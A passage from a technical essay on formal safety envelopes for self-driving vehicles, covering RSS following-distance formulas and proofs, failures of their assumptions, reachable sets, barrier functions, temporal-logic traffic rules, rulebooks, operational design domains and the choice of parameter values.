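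The difference between the two cars' braking accounts for 56.3 of the 79.1 metres, and the half-second reaction delay for 15. The remaining 7.9 metres are needed in case the follower is accelerating when the front car brakes, and nearly all of this comes from having to stop from 31 m/s instead of 30. The formula *SanDRA* uses for the German rule leaves out this possibility and would give 71.3 metres.

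### Collisions before the cars have stopped

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, but they could in principle collide earlier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule this out by comparing speeds. In the worst case, the front car always loses speed faster than the follower. If the follower is slower at first, the gap grows until their speeds are equal. After that, the follower is faster, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula covers the end. In the example, the front car stops after 3.75 seconds. The follower is then 40.5 metres behind, still travelling at 18 m/s, and needs all of that distance to stop.

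This argument works only if b is smaller than B, a condition that Hasuo calls crucial. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use it in their proof but leave it out of the lemma that states the formula, where an engineer would look for it. In an outside check of RSS supported by Intel, Koopman and colleagues showed what goes wrong without it.

Suppose a car travelling at 35 m/s comes up behind a loaded lorry travelling at 25 m/s. An engineer might reasonably set B to 4 m/s² for the lorry and b to 8 m/s² for the car, and keep the other values as before. The formula gives a safe distance of 20.6 metres, but from that distance the car would hit the lorry while both were still braking. The formula allows this because it compares only the positions where the two vehicles would stop, and the car's calculated stopping position is just behind the lorry's.

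For this case, Koopman and colleagues also calculate the gap at the moment the two speeds are equal. The gap between the car and the lorry shrinks by 5.75 metres during the response time. The car is then 13 m/s faster than the lorry but losing speed 4 m/s² more quickly, so the gap shrinks by another 13²/8, or 21.1 metres, before their speeds match. The safe distance is therefore 26.9 metres. Engineers have to use the larger of the two results whenever the follower has the better brakes and is still faster after its response time. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2015), in *Traffic model by braking capability and response time*, had already noticed that comparing stopping positions misses some collisions. Keeping b below B also avoids the problem, but makes the gap longer than the follower needs.

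### Proper response, and why it is enough

In RSS, a situation is dangerous whenever the gap is smaller than the safe distance, even if a crash isn't close and nobody has braked. In the example, a follower that gradually closes the gap to 70 metres is in a dangerous situation, although most human drivers would feel comfortable at that distance.

The follower must then give what RSS calls the proper response. For the first ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off while the gap is too short. The front car must brake no harder than B.

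Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a follower that always responds this way never hits the car ahead. They divide the drive into stretches that each begin with a safe gap, and show that no stretch can contain a collision.

The first stretch begins when the follower sets off, which it may do only if the gap is safe. While parked, it could not have run into anyone. If the gap then stays safe for the rest of the drive, there is no collision, because the gap would have to become unsafe before it reached zero.

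Otherwise the gap at some moment shrinks to the minimum safe distance, and the follower begins its proper response. The formula allowed for the worst the follower can do under that response, so the follower cannot hit the front car before it has restored a safe gap or stopped. If it has restored the gap, a new stretch begins. If it has stopped, it waits until the gap is safe, and the front car cannot roll back into it because cars only move forwards. A new stretch begins when the follower sets off again, and the same reasoning applies for the rest of the drive.

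In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked this result with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Their proof relies on a condition that stays true throughout the drive: if both cars began to brake now, the follower at b and the front car at B, the follower would stop behind the front car. When the gap is safe, the follower can accelerate as much as the rules permit for a whole response time without violating the condition. Otherwise, it brakes, which also preserves the condition.

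In Strauss and Mitsch's model, the follower can choose any acceleration within the car's limits while the gap is safe. The proof therefore applies whether the car is controlled by a cautious driver, an erratic driver, or a newly retrained neural network, as long as something makes the vehicle brake when the gap becomes too short.

### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee holds only while the front car brakes no harder than B. If the follower keeps the 79.1-metre gap from the example but the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the front car stops in 45 metres, 11.3 metres less than the stopping distance used in the formula. In the worst case, the follower hits it at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h).

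A front car can stop almost at once if it hits something solid, such as a large boulder that suddenly falls onto the road, a case given by Koopman and colleagues. If the front car stops instantly, the follower in the example needs 135.4 metres to stop but has only 79.1, and in the worst case it hits the front car at 21.2 m/s (76 km/h).

A follower could stay safe by always assuming that the front car might stop instantly, but it would then have to stay 135.4 metres, or 4.5 seconds, behind every car on the motorway. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because it treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They add that a front car that keeps its own safe distance will not run into a stationary car, so the follower may reasonably assume that it won't. This argument is reasonable for a line of cars that all keep a safe distance,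 but it doesn't cover a front car that hits some other obstacle, such as a boulder.

Hasuo defends the assumption by arguing that nobody would hold the follower responsible for a collision if a comet hit the front car and stopped it instantly. This is a fair answer about blame, which RSS models as much as it models safety. It is less satisfying as a definition of safe operation, because the passengers are still in a crash regardless of who is responsible.

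If an assumption is broken, the guarantee no longer holds, but a collision is not certain. If the follower in the example was not accelerating and could brake at 8 m/s², it would stop in 71.3 metres and avoid hitting the front car even if that car had stopped instantly. *ScenePilot* (2026) points out that the formula's cautious assumptions about response and braking can overestimate the distance a car needs to avoid a collision.

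The assumptions about the follower can fail too. Koopman and colleagues mention brakes that fade as they overheat or get wet from a puddle, roads that suddenly ice over, and a cargo spill of slime eels. The two cars can also have different grip on the same stretch of road. On a snowy day, the front car might brake on a cleared tyre track while the follower, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice.

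Traffic from other lanes causes a different kind of failure. The inductive proof holds only if the gap shrinks gradually, so that the follower starts to respond while it still has the full safe distance. A car that cuts in 20 metres ahead makes the gap far too short at once, so the single-lane rule cannot guarantee anything. RSS has further rules for such cases.

### Checking one pair of cars at a time

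On a real road there may be twenty vehicles nearby, and predicting what they might all do together is impractical. Even if each could only brake, continue or accelerate, there would be about 3.5 billion combinations.

RSS avoids this by considering the vehicle with each of the others separately, so twenty neighbours require twenty small calculations. Each pair gives an upper limit on the vehicle's acceleration, which is negative if the vehicle has to brake. The vehicle obeys the lowest of these limits and so satisfies all of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call these star-shape calculations, presumably because the pairs radiate from the vehicle like the points of a star.

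This works because the duties in RSS are compatible. A car between a fast follower and a braking leader must brake at b or more because of the car ahead, and at no more than B because of the car behind. With the values in the example, it can choose anything from 4 to 8 m/s². If RSS also required a car to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind, the middle car would have to accelerate and brake at once. To resolve that contradiction, a checker would have to consider all three cars together, and the proof would need a different method.

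Each calculation also takes little computing power because it uses only present values. Hasuo considers it crucial that RSS reduces future safety to a condition that a vehicle can check now. The checker evaluates one line of arithmetic and compares the result with the gap. It doesn't have to simulate the next ten seconds because the proof already covers them. Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization* describes open-source software that works this way, checking the vehicle against each surrounding object individually.

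### What the formula takes from elsewhere

The wording of this rule, like that of the rest of RSS, does not depend on training data. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes RSS as treating each vehicle as a black box and imposing a contract on it, and says the proofs are feasible because the rules are simple. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) points out that this simplicity also lets outsiders check compliance. An assessor without access to the follower's software could find every moment when the gap was too short, given the agreed parameter values and an accurate record of both cars' positions and speeds.

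The formula can't be used, however, until someone chooses fixed values for ρ, a, b and B. According to Hasuo, these depend on factors such as traffic law, regional customs and the vehicle's specifications. Hasuo's example uses the same acceleration and braking values as the one above (2, 4 and 8 m/s²) and cites a study that calibrated RSS with recordings of everyday driving. Even these textbook values may therefore partly reflect how people drive in practice.

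A learned component can also supply a value while the vehicle is moving. *VLM-CASE* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to adapt the envelope to the surroundings. It keeps the RSS formula, with an extra margin for poor visibility, but calculates the follower's braking from the model's estimate of the road surface condition. This makes sense because a car needs more room on ice. But if the model classifies an icy road as dry, the formula will give a distance that is much too short.

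The remaining inputs are the gap and the two speeds, which the vehicle has to measure again for every check. Intel's software gets them from a list of objects that other software has extracted from the sensor data. If a car goes undetected, as the wheelchair user did, it is missing from the list and Intel's software cannot check the distance to it.

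## Extending the envelope to other traffic and stating where it applies

On a real road, there are also other road users beside the vehicle, in side streets and hidden behind parked buses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues build RSS from five common-sense rules, one of which is "Do not hit someone from behind". The others are to avoid cutting in recklessly, to treat right of way as "given, not taken", to be careful where visibility is limited, and to avoid an accident whenever that is possible without causing another. Each of these needs more definitions and more assumptions about other people than the rule against hitting someone from behind.

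### Cutting in

RSS measures every car's position in two directions, along the lane and across it. Two cars can collide only if they are close in both, so RSS counts a situation as dangerous only when both distances are too short. Cars driving side by side on a motorway have no lengthways gap, but they are safe as long as the sideways gap is large enough.

The safe sideways distance comes from the same kind of worst case as the following distance. During the response time, both cars accelerate sideways towards each other as much as the rules allow. Each then brakes sideways until it stops drifting, and they must end up at least a small margin apart because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

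Suppose the response time is 0.5 seconds, the sideways acceleration is at most 0.2 m/s², the sideways braking is at least 0.8 m/s² and the margin is 10 centimetres. Two cars holding their lanes need 16 centimetres between them. If one is moving toward the other at 1 m/s, they need 1.41 metres.

Under RSS, who has to respond depends on which of the two distances became too short last. When a car cuts in 20 metres ahead on a motorway, the lengthways gap was already too short while the cars were in separate lanes, and the sideways gap becomes too short last. The proper response is therefore sideways, and the car cutting in must stop moving across. The car behind is holding its lane, so it has no sideways movement to stop and has already met its basic duty.

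If the other driver fails to respond properly, the rule about avoidable accidents still requires the car behind to brake or swerve, provided that some manoeuvre would avoid the collision without breaking the car's duties to anyone else. To find such a manoeuvre, RSS assumes that the offending car will keep its present acceleration, or stop if it is braking. Because this is only a guess about a driver who has just broken the rules, the duty is to make a best effort, with no guarantee of avoiding the collision.

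### Right of way

At junctions and merges, RSS assigns each car a route and gives some routes priority. Two cars on crossing routes are at a safe distance if the one without priority can still stop before it enters the other's route. They are also safe if one is ahead and the other could stop behind it, or if they cannot reach the crossing point at the same time.

A green light gives a route priority, but a car with a green light must still stop for someone stuck in the junction if there is room to stop. If a vehicle cannot predict which route another car will take, it has to check every route that car could take.

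The same scheme covers pedestrians, with different parameters. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², a person standing in a residential street needs 50 centimetres of clear space in every direction. For someone running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give roughly 15 metres. The stopping formula gives only about 5 metres with the same parameters, so either the paper relies on an unstated assumption or the 15-metre figure is wrong. Writing the definition down has the advantage that a reader can find such a discrepancy with a pocket calculator.

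The priority rules also excuse some collisions. If a pedestrian is waiting at a zebra crossing with a red light, the vehicle may drive past at normal speed. If the pedestrian then steps out too late for the vehicle to stop, the vehicle is not responsible.

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) presents a rival model from the chip maker Nvidia, which leaves right of way out of the collision rules. The vehicle must respond to any threatened collision, whoever has priority. Nistér and colleagues argue that basic collision avoidance shouldn't depend on reading a traffic light or a sign that forbids U-turns at certain times, because a mistake in reading them could switch off the protection. This is a good argument for anyone who wants the checker to rely on as little learned perception as possible. However, because standing still is always allowed, a vehicle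 can drive into a junction and stop there without breaking the rules, and the robotaxis that blocked fire engines would also have complied.

### People and cars the vehicle cannot see

RSS lets a vehicle assume that hidden road users keep within certain speeds, which depend on the place and on who has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include these limits because a car that assumed the worst possible road user in every hidden spot could never pull out from beside a building. However far it could see, a fast enough car might be approaching just out of view. With the limits, a driver passing a parked bus may assume that no car hidden by it is moving sideways quickly. Similarly, the original paper lets the vehicle assume that a child behind a parked car will not jump out.

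Those speeds matter a great deal. Suppose a vehicle passes a parked bus with 1.5 metres between them, and a child steps out from in front of the bus at a speed of w metres per second. She reaches the vehicle's path after 1.5/w seconds. The vehicle is travelling at v, takes ρ seconds to respond and brakes at b. If it is far enough away when she appears, it can stop. If it is too close to stop, it must get past before she reaches its path. One or the other is always possible if the time it takes to cover its own stopping distance at speed v is no longer than the time she needs:

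ρ + v/2b ≤ 1.5/w

With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the greatest safe speed depends on w as follows:

- If the child walks at 1.4 m/s, the vehicle may drive at 25 km/h.
- If she hurries at 2 m/s, it may drive at 11 km/h.
- If she runs at 10 km/h, it may drive at less than 2 km/h.
- If nobody steps out, the bus imposes no limit at all.

(Even at these speeds, she could walk into the vehicle's side.) Physics doesn't determine which of these lines to choose. Most people would probably think that 2 km/h past every parked bus is absurd and that 50 km/h past a school bus is reckless, but these are judgements about how much risk to accept for how much delay. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) varies the judgement by location. It says it is unreasonable to expect pedestrians to jump into a main road, but reasonable to expect it near a school, where the vehicle must take more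 care. That seems sensible, but it departs from the original paper's blanket assumption about the child, and somebody still has to decide which streets count as near a school.

### Collisions with nobody responsible

Assumptions about hidden traffic can also mean that no one is to blame for a crash. Suppose a vehicle follows another car at the proper distance, and a third car is stopped further ahead, out of the vehicle's sight. The car in front swerves at the last moment and misses the stopped car. The vehicle has no room to swerve and hits it.

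The vehicle kept a safe distance from the car in front and was allowed to assume that this car was doing the same with anything ahead of it. The driver who swerved broke that rule but wasn't in the collision, and the stationary car did nothing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no one is clearly responsible. With the motorway values used earlier (30 m/s and a following distance of 79.1 metres), the vehicle would hit the stationary car at about 73 km/h in the worst case, so this is a significant gap in the definition.

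They then prove that if all road users follow all the rules, including those about hidden traffic, no collisions can occur. Without hidden traffic, they apply the same kind of induction as for the car-following rule to each pair of cars. For hidden traffic, they argue that a road user that hides two others from each other must be keeping a safe distance from both, so the swerving car could never have come so close to the stationary one.

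The theorem is a useful check that the rules don't contradict one another, but it applies less to real roads than its name, "utopia", suggests. It assumes that everyone follows the rules, so one drunk driver is enough to break its premise. A single vehicle among ordinary drivers is guaranteed only not to be the one that broke the rules. The theorem also keeps the following-distance rule's assumptions about brakes, tyres and boulders, and assumes that everyone sees visible traffic correctly. The published proof considers only views blocked by other road users, although the paper's first example of a blocked view is a building. The rule on hidden traffic may well cover buildings too, but that proof doesn't show it. Nor does the theorem require cars to move, so a city in which every car stayed parked would satisfy it.

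### Reachable sets

RSS assigns each driver one emergency behaviour. A more general method calculates a reachable set for each road user around the vehicle, which contains every position that road user could occupy within a time limit, given bounds on how it can move. The vehicle then looks for a path that avoids all of these sets. This works for any road shape and covers drivers who do something other than brake in their lane.

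However, the sets grow quickly, and in busy traffic they soon cover the whole road. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s² will be somewhere within a 5-metre stretch after one second and within a stretch of nearly 33 metres after three seconds, before allowing for steering.

Planners get around this by looking only a short way ahead and always keeping an escape manoeuvre available. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), the vehicle starts with a verified fail-safe manoeuvre and accepts a new path only if another such manoeuvre will be available at the next step. If it finds no such path, it carries out the manoeuvre it verified last. Gentle emergency stops take longer, so the planner has to predict further ahead and the vehicle drives too cautiously. The planner uses fail-safe braking of 4 m/s² as a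 compromise. *SanDRA*, in which a large language model proposes the manoeuvres, uses other drivers' most likely paths to check traffic rules but their full reachable sets to check for collisions. A poor prediction of a driver's most likely path can therefore lead to a breach of traffic law, but shouldn't lead to a crash.

The vehicle's own movements are also uncertain, and *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) tests a method that accounts for this. The test used a simplified car, with disturbances and measurement errors, in a traffic scenario with six other vehicles. Dividing the other vehicles' movements into 0.1-second slices produced 170 regions that the car had to avoid. The algorithm took 64 seconds to prove that the planned path was safe. That is quick for an offline proof, but the slices cover less than three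 seconds of driving per vehicle, so this version could not check paths while the car is driving.

Nvidia's model also works with regions of space and time. Each road user has a claimed set, which covers everywhere it might be if it brakes at any rate from a required minimum to its maximum. Before two claimed sets overlap, both road users must brake and steady their steering, or do something at least as helpful. A claimed set never grows while its road user does this, so the sets never overlap if everyone complies. The model clearly resembles RSS, and Mobileye complained in *Innovation Requires Originality* that reading Nvidia's paper was like looking in a mirror.

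Nistér and colleagues handle steering and braking together, which they say lets a vehicle push diagonally into a congested lane at low speed. A rule that requires either the lengthways or the sideways distance to be safe would forbid this, because at some point during the move neither is. Nvidia's introduction supports this claim with diagrams but reports no measurements.

*Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) shows that all these models calculate how close two cars will come to colliding from a given starting position, and classify the position as unsafe if they would collide. The models differ in how they assume the cars will move, so choosing among them largely means deciding how dangerously to assume other drivers will behave. In RSS, each car brakes at one fixed rate. In the Safety Force Field, the cars may choose any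 of their approved stopping manoeuvres, and the position is unsafe if any pair of these collides. A comparison of full reachable sets allows every physically possible movement by both cars, so it rules out far more positions. In a worst-case game, the other driver actively tries to cause a crash while the vehicle does its best to avoid one.

### Barrier functions

RSS doesn't restrict the vehicle until the gap becomes too short, and then requires it to brake. A barrier function makes the restriction gradual. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the edge of the envelope, and they require that h never fall faster than some constant k times h. The closer the vehicle gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses.

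For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, h can be the gap minus the braking distance v²/2b. The gap shrinks at rate v, and if the vehicle accelerates at rate a, its braking distance grows at va/b. The requirement then becomes a limit on acceleration:

a ≤ b(kh/v − 1)

At 20 m/s with braking of 4 m/s², the braking distance is 50 metres. This example uses a k of 0.5 per second and ignores the response time. When the obstacle is 90 metres away, the vehicle may no longer accelerate. At 70 metres it must brake at 2 m/s², and at 50 metres at the full 4 m/s². A simple switch would allow it to accelerate until the gap equalled the braking distance. The limit never requires more than 4 m/s² while the vehicle is inside the envelope, so the vehicle can always comply. In denser traffic it is much harder to find an h with this property.

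Leung and colleagues define a stricter version of this condition, which allows only actions that keep their safety measure from falling at all. They also show how much the result depends on assumptions about what each driver can do. In one merging example, they limited the steering and acceleration of a fast car already in the lane and the top speed of the car joining it, so that most of the responsibility fell on the merging car. In another, they tied the limits to speed. A car at its lowest speed kept its full steering but only a fifth of its acceleration, and a car at top speed had the reverse. The unsafe regions changed noticeably in both cases. They set these limits by hand but would like to learn them from driving data.

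### Traffic law in temporal logic

Some rules concern the order in which things happen, so they cannot be expressed as a safe distance. In Germany, for example, a car must not normally overtake on the right. A car that does so is first behind the other car, then to its right, then in front of it. It may keep a safe distance throughout, and none of the three positions is illegal by itself.

Temporal logic is a formal language for such sequences. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, use it to write German rules for dual carriageways. They split each rule into a premise, which states when it applies, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must do. Exceptions in the law become extra conditions in the premise. The ban on passing on the right comes out roughly as:

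□( ¬diverging-lane ∧ ¬acceleration-lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ (¬built-up ∨ motorway) ⇒ ¬(behind ∧ ○(behind U right U in-front)) )

The box means "always", the circle means "at the next moment" and U means "until". The other symbols are the usual ones for "not", "and", "or" and "implies". Under the formula, the car must never pass another car on the right, moving from behind it to its right side and then in front of it, unless the passing car is in a lane that splits off or joins, in dense traffic, or on an ordinary road in a town. Software can turn the formula into a small state machine that steps through a drive and reports violations, and a checker could run the same machine on the road.

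Esterle and colleagues ran their rules on recordings of human drivers merging in Germany and China:

- About 1% of vehicles in the German recording broke the zipper rule, under which cars from two merging lanes take turns. In the Chinese recording, more than 2% did.
- Roughly one lane change in four, in both countries, left too little distance to the car behind.
- German drivers were too close to the car ahead about 8% of the time, and Chinese drivers about 4%.

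These figures could mean that people drive badly or that the formulas are too strict. The researchers note that a violation rate close to 100% would probably indicate an error in the formula, and they used the recordings to correct their definitions. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but if engineers kept adjusting the formulas until human drivers passed every rule, the formulas would describe drivers' habits instead of the law.

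Writing the rules out also reveals contradictions. On a motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way over joining traffic, but the zipper rule requires drivers to let others in. German law doesn't define either rule as an exception to the other, and after a crash in a zipper merge the courts often divide the blame. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes to find such conflicts automatically by converting each rule into a model with clocks and running the models side by side.

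Others have formalised more of the law. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists work by Maierhofer and colleagues on interstate and intersection rules. It also lists TR2MTL, which uses a large language model to translate traffic rules into logic. A person would have to check those translations closely, because otherwise the definition of safe operation, which is meant to be independent of learning, would come from a learned model.

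### Ranking rules that conflict

Even consistent laws can be impossible to obey all at once. If an obstacle appears in the lane and the vehicle cannot stop in time, it has to hit the obstacle or cross a double solid line, and a plain list of rules would forbid both. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy handled such conflicts.

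Each rule in a rulebook scores a possible outcome by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule against harming people might measure the energy that a collision transfers to their bodies. The rules are also ranked by priority. If avoiding collisions ranks above respecting lane markings, the vehicle crosses the line to avoid a collision, provided that the other lane is empty. Some pairs of rules can stay unranked, which leaves the choice between them to developers. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses the same scheme and allows rules to come from local culture and consumer expectations as well as law.

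A strict ranking of rules does not weigh how much is gained on one rule against how much is lost on another. If keeping a set clearance from a parked car ranks above staying in the lane, the vehicle will cross the lane boundary to gain even the last few centimetres of that clearance. If the order is reversed, it will squeeze past the car rather than touch the boundary. Censi and colleagues show both behaviours in a planning experiment.

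In a more troubling experiment, Censi and colleagues gave the planner of a Renault Zoe travelling at 9.5 m/s false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 m/s. They limited its braking to 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid a crash. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more time to slow down. When they ranked collisions that would be its own fault above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, which was a harder crash. If it braked at once, that impact would come at about 15 km/h. Censi and colleagues say this example fully captures the concept behind RSS. That is a little unfair, since RSS also requires the vehicle to avoid a crash where it can, but the example does show that ranking collisions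 by responsibility instead of harm can lead to a harder crash.

They think regulators, not engineers, should settle the priorities for safety and liability after public discussion. In a doer and checker design, it would make sense to give the checker only the few highest-priority rules and leave the rest to the doer. The checker would also need a threshold for when an action is bad enough to block, because a rulebook only compares one action with another.

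### Writing the operational design domain

Developers can write rules for a limited domain first and extend them later. Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules for its limited operating domain. They estimate that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, in a dozen or so priority groups. Esterle and colleagues likewise began by limiting their domain to cars under 3.5 tonnes on dual carriageways. They left out pedestrians, cyclists, breakdowns, road signs and poor visibility, and postponed formalising right of way.

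An ODD therefore does much of the work of making the envelope short enough to check. Each condition should name something measurable, say which rules it makes unnecessary and say how the vehicle will know that it still holds. For the lorry restricted to motorways in dry daylight, part of the ODD might look like this:

| Condition | What the envelope can then leave out | How the lorry checks it |
|---|---|---|
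| Motorways only | Traffic lights, crossings, oncoming traffic | Satellite position and a map |
| At most 80 km/h | Stopping distances at higher speeds | Wheel sensors |
| Daylight | Shorter sight distances at night | Clock, position and a light sensor |
| Dry road | Longer braking distances | Rain sensor and wheel slip, or a camera that looks ahead |
| No roadworks | Temporary lanes and hand signals | Published notices, or a camera that recognises cones |
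| No people on the carriageway | Rules for pedestrians | A pedestrian detector |

The upper rows need no learned component, although a map can be out of date. Simple instruments are not enough for the lower rows. Wheel slip reveals ice only once the lorry is on it, and a crew that started work ten minutes ago won't be in the published notices. To detect these hazards earlier, the lorry has to interpret camera images, and the components that do this best are learned.

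This is circular, because developers train the detectors mostly on data from inside the ODD and then rely on them to detect when the lorry has left it. If a detector misses roadworks because it has rarely seen any, the checker will go on applying rules that no longer fit. The problem is worst in the last row, because a driver whose car has broken down may well be walking along the hard shoulder even if the ODD excludes pedestrians. Excluding them removes the rules that would have protected this driver, and the lorry can detect that it has left the ODD only if the detector works.

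Engineers can reduce the problem by defining a condition by its effect. "No fog" requires a judgement about the weather, but "the sensors can currently detect a test object at 150 metres" is closer to a measurement, and it also covers smoke and a dirty lens. Leung and colleagues similarly propose describing weather by how it changes visibility and manoeuvrability. The crude rule against driving into anything solid is also worth keeping, even where the ODD excludes obstacles. Some conditions, such as a police officer directing traffic, have no simple physical measure, and for these the vehicle probably can't avoid learned perception.

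### Words the law leaves open

Narrowing the ODD removes rules, but the remaining rules still contain words that lawmakers deliberately left vague. For example, German law allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed, and court rulings set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they also used 10 km/h. They found no official value for "dense" traffic and defined it as eight or more vehicles within 20 metres.

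A formula can also omit part of a rule unintentionally. The law requires drivers who have overtaken to move back to the right "as soon as possible". Esterle and colleagues relaxed this rule so that it only forbids moving back before there is a safe distance to the car behind. A car that stayed in the left lane indefinitely would satisfy their version but break the law. They state the change openly, so a lawyer could object to it, but someone who saw only the formula might never notice it.

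Nistér and colleagues acknowledge that giving way seems harder to define than avoiding obstacles. Under the international convention on road traffic, a driver who must give way may not force others to change speed or direction "abruptly", so whether a driver has given way depends on what counts as abrupt. If someone pulls out and a car has to slow from 50 to 30 km/h within 30 metres, it brakes at about 2 m/s². With 60 metres, it brakes half as hard. Nistér and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that turns into a main road and gets stuck behind a stationary car. At some point its duty to give way ends and the traffic behind becomes responsible for slowing down, but they don't say exactly when.

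Vague phrases such as "when it is safe to do so" are easier to deal with, because the envelope defines what is safe and engineers can replace the phrase with a safe distance. "Undue" delay is harder to define, as is the German ban on driving so slowly "without good reason" that traffic is held up. Engineers can set a threshold for how slow is too slow, but nobody has a formula for a good reason. It might be a loose dog, a passenger who feels ill or a funeral procession, and a driver recognises it by understanding why people use roads. Engineers can have the checker enforce a minimum speed and accept that it will sometimes be wrong, or they can leave the matter to the doer, whose judgement of what counts as a good reason will depend on its training data.

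## Choosing the numbers in the envelope

A rule with no vague words in it still doesn't define safe driving until somebody sets its numbers. The car-following formula accepts any values for the follower's response time, acceleration and braking, and for the front car's braking. With both cars travelling at 30 m/s, the values in the earlier example (0.5 seconds, 2 m/s², 4 m/s² and 8 m/s²) gave a minimum safe distance of 79.1 metres. Changing one value at a time gives these results:

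| Change to the example | Minimum safe distance | Vehicles per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 m | 1,280 |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 39.1 m | 2,450 |
| Follower brakes at 3 m/s², on a wet road | 119.2 m | 870 |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² instead of 8 | 60.4 m | 1,650 |
| Follower takes 1 second to respond instead of 0.5 | 102.8 m | 1,000 |

The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum distance. Each car then takes up that distance plus 5 metres, and 108,000 metres of traffic passes a given point in an hour. The wet-road figure assumes that the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², perhaps because it has better tyres. If the wet road limited it to 6 m/s², the distance would be 100.4 metres.

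Raising the follower's assumed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² halves the following distance to 39.1 metres and nearly doubles the flow, which gives anyone who wants a fast vehicle or an uncongested road a reason to choose the higher figure. But if a follower at that distance can brake at only 4 m/s², it could hit the front car at about 64 km/h.

Researchers disagree about how much RSS slows traffic. Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) presents it as a way to eliminate accidents without reducing throughput, while Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) report that its long following distances make traffic less efficient. Either could be right, depending on the parameter values and the speed of traffic. With the original values, a lane carries about 1,880 vehicles an hour at 10 m/s, far more than at 30 m/s, so cautious values may slow a busy road without blocking it.

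### Who chooses the values

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted the discussion with regulators to happen while companies were still developing their vehicles. Involving someone besides the manufacturer makes sense because a short following distance helps the vehicle's passengers arrive sooner but puts part of the risk on the people in the car ahead, who have no say in it.

Developers can't avoid the choice by using physical limits either. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies its open-source RSS software, traces the figures of 4 and 8 m/s² to a rule of thumb from German driving schools, but notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². Assuming 12 m/s² for the front car would lengthen the example's distance to 97.9 metres. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) objects that the hardest-braking vehicle, such as a race car, would then always determine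 the following distance. It describes the RSS parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness", which developers can adjust to each place.

Regulators have set few of these numbers. In a January 2022 overview of its own standard, the engineering society IEEE could cite only two (IEEE, 2022). Germany's rules for autonomous vehicles allow the assumption that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². With that limit, the distance in the example would be 90.4 metres. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The draft of the UN's 2026 global regulation sets no quantitative requirements for driving.

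The standard IEEE 2846-2022 lists the kinds of assumption that developers must consider in common scenarios. When the vehicle is following another road user, the only assumption listed is a maximum for how hard that road user will brake. If another road user is following the vehicle, developers must also consider that road user's response time, maximum acceleration and minimum braking. Each assumption is an inequality, such as β ≤ β_max for the braking of the road user ahead, but the standard gives no value for β_max. It requires only that the assumptions cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

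The working group's review of 30 technical documents shows how much this leaves open. One document reports an average walking speed of 1.5 m/s at a crossing without signals, another a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers, and a third a running speed of 12.4 m/s, which is about as fast as anyone has ever sprinted. In the earlier example of a vehicle passing a parked bus, the vehicle could drive at 22 km/h if it assumed a child moving at 1.5 m/s. If it assumed 4.6 m/s, no speed would be low enough, because the child would reach its path before it could respond.

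IEEE's catalogue lists the standard as active, with one amendment, 2846a-2025. The amendment adds scenarios and types of road user, according to a status report by IEEE (2024). A separate recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, gives developers methods for identifying and checking suitable values, though the choice is still largely theirs. According to the working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction.

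### Calibrating on human driving

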